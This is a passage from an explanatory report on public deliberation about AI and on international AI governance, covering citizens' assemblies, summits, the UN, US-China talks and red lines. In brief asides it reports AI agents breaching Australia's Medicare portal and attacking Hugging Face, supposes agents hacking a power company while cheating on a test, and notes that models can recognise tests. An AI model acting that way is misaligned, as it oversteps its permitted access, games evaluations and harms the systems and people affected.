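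Creating a committee dedicated to AI has been harder. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one.

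## Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation

Politicians can find majorities on either side of an argument in polls about AI, partly because respondents answer within seconds and rarely have to weigh one aim against another. Public deliberation takes longer. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, a method called sortition, and usually balance the draw so that the group resembles the population. They give the group evidence and time to discuss it, then ask for recommendations with reasons.

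In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen to a few hundred people write proposals together over several days. In a deliberative poll, a larger group answers the same questions before and after discussion, so researchers can measure how opinions change as people learn more.

### From a letter in the post to 20 proposals

An assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how it worked. The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random. They received completed questionnaires from 734 people, 177 of whom were willing to attend for four days.

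The volunteers included a larger share of graduates and a smaller share of people on the political right than the 734 respondents. The organisers therefore adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the final group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics. Graduates made up about 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the 40 people who took part. But balancing can only correct for traits that organisers measure. The 2.5% of invited people who volunteered may have been unusually curious or worried about AI, and the selection didn't account for this.

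On the first day, a professor explained how AI works and two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation and data security. More experts took questions the next day. Facilitators from Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, ran the discussions. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a paper by the think tank Demos about a consultation on social care in London, describes a facilitator's job as structuring the conversation, keeping time and making sure everyone gets a chance to speak.

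The Swiss members sorted their concerns into eight groups, cut these to five, and wrote proposals for each, voting where they disagreed. Their 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, an independent body to check ethical standards, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

The last step is to deliver the results to someone who can act on them, and this was the weakest part of the Swiss process. Two universities organised the assembly, and no official had promised to respond. The EPFL AI Center plans to publicise the proposals and explore how they could contribute to future debates.

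### Why size matters

If a minority makes up 5% of the population, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes none of its members is 0.95^*n*, or about 29% for a panel of 24. Small panels are common. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a jury of 24 people who met in late 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare and called for strong legislation.

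| Panel size | Chance that the minority is missing | Chance that it has one member or none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 88% |
| 24, as in the Irish jury | 29% | 66% |
| 40, as in the Swiss assembly | 13% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4% |

The last column matters because someone who is the only member of a minority in their group may not want to speak for everyone like them. Organisers can use balancing to reserve places for a minority, but only if they think of it beforehand.

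Measuring opinion takes even more people. If half the population supports a proposal, support in a random group of 40 will usually fall between 35% and 65%. In a group of 500, the range is about 46% to 54%. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what the whole country would decide after the same discussion, though the members' reasons may still be useful.

### What governments and companies have asked

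The Belgian government held a panel on AI in early 2024, when it was chairing meetings of the EU's national ministers. It sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people, according to Agence Europe (2024). Over three weekends, they discussed what Europe should do about AI in the next five years. They wanted more investment and AI that supports workers instead of replacing them. Members wanted stricter rules than the EU AI Act on deepfakes and on keeping a person involved in decisions, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel.

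Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the panel's members presented nine messages to politicians and companies in May 2024. A month later, EU leaders adopted the EU's priorities for the next five years. But the government had asked the panel for broad "visions" instead of specific recommendations, so it is hard to say whether anyone followed the messages.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a US deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law that was held in October 2025. The researchers compared 254 participants with a control group of 340 people who hadn't taken part, which helps separate the effects of deliberation from those of news stories during the same weeks. Colorado replaced the law seven months later, but by then lawsuits over the law had given legislators a more pressing reason to act than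 the poll.

The Lab ran a larger exercise the next month with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents online. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action.

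The companies welcomed the results without saying what they would change. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the forum a possible blueprint for more consultation. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that joined the forum, also asked about agents in its international online consultations, the Global Dialogues.

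### When developers ask the public

Developers can act on the public's answers immediately, because they control how their models behave. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who promotes citizens' assemblies and has advised OpenAI, describes several attempts to do this in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, the model was less biased than one that followed principles written by Anthropic's staff.

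The experiment showed that a company can turn public input into a working model. However, participants voted on short statements online without discussing them, so the experiment was closer to a survey than an assembly. It also didn't become Anthropic's normal practice. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with help from Claude and a few outside experts.

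OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views. In a later exercise, published in August 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. Their preferences mostly matched OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. This was a clearer result than any of the government panels produced, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept.

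Companies also have commercial reasons to consult people. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them. Their employers mainly involved outsiders to make products more valuable to customers or to comply with rules. The sample wasn't representative of frontier developers, but the finding fits the exercises above. Those exercises asked how a chatbot or an agent should behave, which can help sell it, but not whether to build a more powerful one.

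### Which questions suit the public

An assembly can't find out whether the virology model's safeguards work, because that requires specialist testing. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* also warns that sharing the details of a technical incident with an assembly could be dangerous. It recommends assemblies for deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and for judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

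Many decisions about AI involve both technical questions and value judgments. Suppose testers estimate that one in every 1,000 determined attackers could get round the virology model's safeguards. Checking that estimate requires technical expertise, but people without technical training can judge as well as anyone whether the risk is low enough, given that the model could also speed up vaccine research. At present the developer mostly makes that judgment. Even under the EU's Code of Practice, each company proposes its own limits. A citizens' assembly could suggest a limit for regulators to adopt instead.

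Testers often won't have a reliable estimate, because there are no settled methods for measuring some of the worst risks. An assembly could still decide what should happen when tests are inconclusive, since testing can't determine which rule a society should prefer. Miotti and Wasil would make the developer stop, while most company policies would let it continue.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a permanent council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot to serve for two years. Members would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions for AI models. The federal centre that tests AI would evaluate how models trained on each constitution performed. Developers could ignore the council, but only if they gave up federal contracts that required one of its constitutions. The council would have real influence over how models behave,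 but would not control how powerful they become.

### Has any exercise dealt with catastrophic risk?

None of the exercises above asked its members how much catastrophic risk they would accept, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. No national assembly appears to have made either question its main subject.

The Swiss assembly suggests that members won't raise the topic unprompted. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 40 members were free to choose their own issues, yet none of their 20 proposals deals with this danger directly. They came closest in their opening message, where they asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

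The experts may have influenced this choice, because the opening talk covered the history of AI, the resources it needs and Swiss projects. Members may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about frontier models. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another forum post, predicted that AI safety wouldn't come up in most assemblies. It warned that politicians might then treat the matter as settled, much as they might have if a climate assembly in the early 1970s had decided that air pollution was urgent and global warming could wait.

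In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published on 23 September 2026, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, called for a global assembly on the speed of frontier development. They think companies and countries would prefer to slow down together if they could trust one another, so they reject the idea that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. They think this trust requires a witness whom all sides believe, and they doubt that evaluators can be that witness while developers engage them and set the risk thresholds.

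A global assembly would be independent of any one developer or country, but that might not persuade the governments that matter most. A random group of 100 people from around the world would include about 17 from China and four from the United States. Neither government would easily accept limits on its own companies from such a group, though a clear recommendation could help politicians who already wanted those limits.

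### Can organisers steer the result?

Organisers choose the question, the experts and the briefing papers, and any of these can influence what members recommend. Petit and Oleart watched two panels from start to finish, the Belgian panel and a 2023 European Commission panel in which 150 people discussed virtual worlds such as the metaverse. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they concluded that the panels mainly built support for policies that suited large technology companies.

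The Commission asked its panel how to develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which assumed that Europe should develop them. An executive from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed his company's promotional video without a critical response. In the last session, a participant was still asking what the metaverse was. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. In Belgium, organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, and most experts spoke positively about AI's potential.

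This is strong evidence that the panels heard a narrow range of views, but weaker evidence that the framing changed their recommendations, because Petit and Oleart had no similar panel that was asked a different question to compare them with. The organisers also didn't control everything, since the Belgian members went further than the AI Act on deepfakes even though they knew what it said.

Learning about a technology can also change people's minds about it. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, reports on a deliberative poll, run with a control group, about using AI to help resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work scheme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive of these uses as they learned about them, and the Swiss participants also became more favourable towards AI. People might react differently if they studied the Hugging Face breach, so whoever chooses the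 material has considerable power over the result.

Organisers can reduce this problem by letting people who disagree check the material. Academics and non-profits checked the material for Stanford's forum on agents. An assembly on catastrophic risk could hear from worried insiders such as Evan Hubinger and from critics such as Heidy Khlaaf. Its members could also call their own witnesses.

### What if the sponsor ignores it?

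Assemblies on other subjects have had very different results, depending largely on what the sponsor had promised. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017. A parliamentary committee studied its work, and about 66% of voters approved changing the constitution to allow this in a referendum the next year. The government of British Columbia promised to hold a referendum on whatever its 2004 assembly on voting reform proposed. It held the referendum, and almost 58% of voters supported the proposal, just below the 60% required.

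In France, President Emmanuel Macron made a looser promise, to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate policy "without filter". His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and the assembly's members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Essays on online consultation in the United States and Singapore, collected in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, also warn that such platforms may have little influence without a commitment from an institution.

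Ireland may become the first real test of a citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee has recommended one twice, most recently in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland's assembly on abortion is an encouraging precedent, but Ireland could settle its own abortion law, whereas it can't decide how American companies train their models except through the EU.

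Making an assembly's decisions binding would create a different problem, because nobody elected its members. Petit and Oleart quote the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." A referendum on the assembly's proposal largely meets this objection, since everyone can vote, but it also brings back the campaigns and spending that assemblies are supposed to avoid.

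### Is it too slow for AI?

The Belgian panel presented its messages three months after its first meeting. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after warning that it might have critical cyber capabilities, so an assembly that started work on the day of the warning couldn't have judged the release in time. Legislation takes longer, though, and an assembly could have met during the years the EU spent on its AI Act without delaying it.

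Landemore suggests working at several speeds. AI models would first interview huge numbers of people and produce a draft statement within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could later replace it. The first stage is technically feasible, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week. But those people were all customers, and the developers would be running a consultation about their own industry. Landemore also cites The Economist's finding that AI models' values are often more extreme than the average person's, so a model's summary could distort what people said.

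*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes holding the assembly before an emergency occurs. Members could decide, for example, how strong the evidence must be before officials halt a model, how long a halt may last without review, and what the public must be told afterwards. Officials could then act within hours under rules that ordinary people had helped to write.

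## International talks and who takes part in them

A citizens' assembly or a parliament can decide when officials should halt a dangerous model, but its decision applies only in its own country. OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal during a run that no Australian official knew about. If a developer published the virology model's weights, people abroad could copy them, and a virus made with the model's help could spread to countries that had banned the model. A government that wants to limit chips also needs help from the countries that make them and those that make the manufacturing equipment.

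Governments also fear falling behind. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two countries can end up racing for the same reason as the two companies in the pacing game, but no court can fine the United States or China for racing the way a government could fine the companies.

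International talks can produce four things, and each generally asks more of governments than the one before:

- **Shared evidence.** Governments agree on what is known about the risks, which commits them to almost nothing.
- **A warning channel.** They tell each other about serious incidents, which means admitting failures to a rival.
- **Common standards.** They test models in similar ways, which may mean changing their own rules.
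- **A binding agreement.** They accept limits and let others check that they keep to them.

By late 2026, governments had plenty of shared evidence and a few common testing methods, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a warning channel. The best-known binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts national security and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies.

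### The summits, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Other governments have since hosted three more, and Switzerland is planning the next.

| Summit | What governments agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio |
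| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and companies made their own commitments | A network of government testing institutes, launched that November |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration | Switzerland took over as host |
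| Geneva, June 2027 | Not yet held | |

After Seoul, more governments signed each successive declaration, but the declarations had less to do with catastrophic risk. The Paris statement covered jobs, energy use and access to AI, and the New Delhi one was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. These are reasonable subjects for a summit, and poorer countries had asked for them. But a government can endorse wider access to AI without doing anything about a model that helps people grow viruses.

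The scientific report and the network of institutes have probably been the most useful results. Members of the network have tested models together and compared methods, so an institute in Japan can learn from a mistake made in Britain. Neither the report nor the network required anyone to accept a limit, which may be why both survived a change of government in Washington.

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the summit plans. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs and reports that sponsors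 will not be allowed undue influence.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. Each year the panel summarises evidence on non-military AI, but it doesn't tell governments what to do. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour. Only Paraguay and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against.

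The first Global Dialogue, a forum for discussion rather than treaty negotiation, took place in Geneva in July 2026. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, said there that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a process open to more than governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

The Security Council has more power because its decisions can bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on the risks of AI. Two days earlier, OpenAI had urged the United States to lead a global effort on safety standards, as diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* reports. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had given the Council a similar warning in July 2023, at its first meeting on AI.

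Neither meeting is known to have produced a binding resolution. Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which include the United States and China. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so a strong resolution would almost certainly have failed.

### What the United States and China agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

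Trump and Xi started a new round of talks at their Washington summit in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House statement that the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

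The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and the channel, but on the name said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Since the two governments described a conversation about a name so differently, they could easily disagree later about what they had promised on safety.

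Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, explained its purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology.

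Even rivals could benefit from exchanging test methods. If American testers found a better way to check whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, Chinese developers could use it on their own models without seeing an American model. Each side would still have to decide how much to reveal, because an opponent could also learn what to look for from a detailed test.

### What happened in Shenzhen

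Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They didn't announce a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, although in its account of the meeting China promised more cooperation on AI. The other details come from each side's separate statements.

Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for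 safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he had also spoken against global regulation of AI during the trip.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports a more general statement from Xi, who called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

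The military pledge covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. An officer who spent a few seconds on each target a computer suggested, and approved them all, would count as "involved". Neither government has said which operations count as major. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), more than a week after the meeting neither had explained how the pledge would work.

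| Subject | What the countries agreed | What neither has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Test its models or act on what it hears |
| Incident channel | Communicate about AI incidents | Report a particular incident or meet a deadline |
| Military AI | Keep people involved in major operations, on Bessent's account | Prove that a person made the decision |
| Guardrails | Set some jointly, on Trump's account | Accept any limit yet |

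These agreements don't commit either country to slow down, share a model or admit inspectors. The two countries kept competing during the talks. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could fill in some of the details then.

### When would anyone use the incident channel?

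If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company while trying to cheat on a test, Chinese officials might think the American government was attacking them. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compare the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which had a similar purpose. But Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it.

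American officials could give this explanation only if they knew what had happened. OpenAI's security team took nearly eight weeks to document the Medicare breach, and no federal law would have required the company to tell the government. The channel would therefore work much better if each government first required its own developers to report incidents.

A communication channel makes it easier for governments to talk during a crisis, but either one can still refuse to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

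### Could middle powers set the terms?

Countries that are neither superpowers nor home to most frontier developers still have customers those developers want. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members use this advantage together by admitting a model to their markets only if it has passed agreed tests before release and its developer has accepted independent audits. The countries could also share laboratories and a system for monitoring incidents.

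Developers have more reason to accept required tests when a larger group requires them. Suppose the tests, including the delay they cause, cost a company $1 billion a year. If only one country required them and the company earned $600 million a year there, it would save money by leaving. If the whole group required them and the company earned $12 billion a year there, it would save money by complying. The combined economies of the places LaForge and Orr list are roughly as large as that of the United States, so few developers would want to give up that market.

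The main difficulty is keeping the group together. If Japan delayed a popular model for testing and South Korea didn't, Korean companies could use it first. The United States could also threaten members with tariffs, as Trump has done over other countries' technology rules. A market rule has much less influence over models a developer uses only internally, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. It also can't stop people from downloading weights a foreign developer has published for free.

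Even so, this is probably the most practical proposal for countries without frontier developers, because they can start without permission from the US or China. The EU already has some of the necessary powers, so other countries could ask for the same tests and evidence instead of inventing their own.

### An international agency

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they called on companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible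 and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China didn't sign. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea didn't either, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. This is awkward for LaForge and Orr, because three of those countries are on their list of middle powers that could lead. But they report that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October.

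The call isn't binding, and it doesn't say what the capability thresholds would be. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' interest in pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions quickly (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Creating an agency could take years, and it would then need staff who could test a frontier model and governments willing to let them in. Signatories could begin sooner by sharing incident reports with one another, which needs no new institution.

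### Red lines

A red line is something that no country or company may do under any circumstances. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people. It called on governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not reached one, though the leaders' call includes some of the same ideas.

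The campaign didn't prescribe a final list of red lines. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of the group AI4NGO gives examples of what governments could forbid, including uses such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and behaviour such as AI improving itself without permission. He thinks a treaty would also need a way to verify compliance and an independent body to enforce it.

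Simple prohibitions are easier to explain than a complicated licensing scheme, and countries that disagree about the pace of AI might still agree on a few of them. The United States and China have already come close to one, on nuclear weapons. But some of the most important red lines would be very hard to check:

| Red line | What an inspector would need | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not pose as a person without saying so | To use the product | Fairly easy |
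| Nobody may release a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction | To test the model before release | Hard, because tests can miss a capability |
| AI may not improve itself without permission | Long-term access to the developer's research | Very hard |
| AI may not control nuclear weapons | Access to secret military systems | Almost impossible from outside |

### Can countries check on each other?

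An international agreement may not last if its members cannot check whether the others are complying. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme while belonging to it. If American officials suspected China of secretly violating an AI agreement, they would have a strong reason to break it themselves.

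The size of a training run is probably the easiest thing to check. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in most American laws, would take 100,000 of these chips about 29 days (10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds), and 1,000 chips nearly eight years. A country would therefore struggle to hide such a run in an ordinary office building, or to hide the electricity it uses, since 100,000 chips need well over 100 megawatts.

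Inspectors who knew where the chips were could enforce a limit on large training runs. But the limit would weaken as chips got faster and better methods needed fewer operations. A developer could also divide the work among several sites, or improve a finished model with much less computing power. And inspectors can't learn by counting chips whether a model refuses to help with weapons or whether a general follows its advice.

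Checking those things requires access to the models and the people who use them. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, and Chinese leaders probably don't want American inspectors either. One compromise would be a neutral inspector who could report whether a country had broken the agreement without revealing how its models work. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a small domestic example, and even there the public couldn't see much of the evidence.

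The proposal for middle powers avoids some of these difficulties, since a company that wants to sell a model has to submit it for testing. A developer could cheat by submitting a safer version than the one it sells, but officials could buy the product and compare the two. The problem that models can recognise tests would remain.

### How civil society takes part

Governments decide who comes to their summits, and they invited few civil society representatives to the one at Bletchley Park. Some civil society participants published a communiqué complaining that the organisers had invited only a small part of their field, and that those present couldn't speak for everyone affected by AI. They asked governments to deal with harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, as well as the dangers of future systems. More than 100 organisations had made a similar complaint in an open letter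 to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak before the summit.

The same policy can address both these complaints and concern about catastrophe. If a rule made companies let outsiders test a model, the tests could uncover both discrimination and dangerous knowledge of virology. But ministers at a two-day summit have limited time, so discussing one subject leaves less time for the other. The summits in Paris and New Delhi had wider agendas and many more participants, so they were closer to what the signatories wanted. The communiqué may have helped, but the French and Indian governments also had their own reasons to talk about investment and development.

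Groups that aren't invited to international talks can hold their own events nearby. In June 2026, critics of the G7, a club of large, rich democracies, met in Geneva to discuss AI and inequality, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026). These events can attract journalists and help campaigners from different countries meet, but ministers don't have to attend or reply.

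Outsiders can take part more directly by contributing scientific advice. Civil society groups reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, and Wang hopes the UN's panel will help define red lines precisely enough to verify. This role suits people with technical expertise better than unions or faith groups, which might have more to say about which risks are acceptable.

Scientists can also talk when their governments won't. Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, a group including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines against AI copying itself without permission or helping make weapons of mass destruction. The participants can't bind their governments, but officials who later want an agreement will have a draft that people from both sides have discussed.

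A Cold War example suggests that such contacts can even help with verification. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Before their governments had agreed to this kind of monitoring, scientists from the two countries showed that it was possible. AI researchers could similarly use a volunteer's data centre to try out ways to confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model.

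### Who is missing

Many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have had little part in these talks. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven major international AI initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley declaration, and Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of testing institutes.

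An engineered pandemic would also harm people in these countries, who often have fewer hospitals and vaccines. They may notice different problems, too. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili, and a testing institute in Nairobi would be more likely to discover this than one in London. In their call, the leaders ask for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing, which would help if it were funded.

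Poorer countries can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, but it has no power over developers. The talks between the United States and China could affect developers much more, but no other country takes part in them. A group of middle powers that controlled access to a large shared market could offer poorer countries something in between, by letting them join and use its test results without building their own laboratories.
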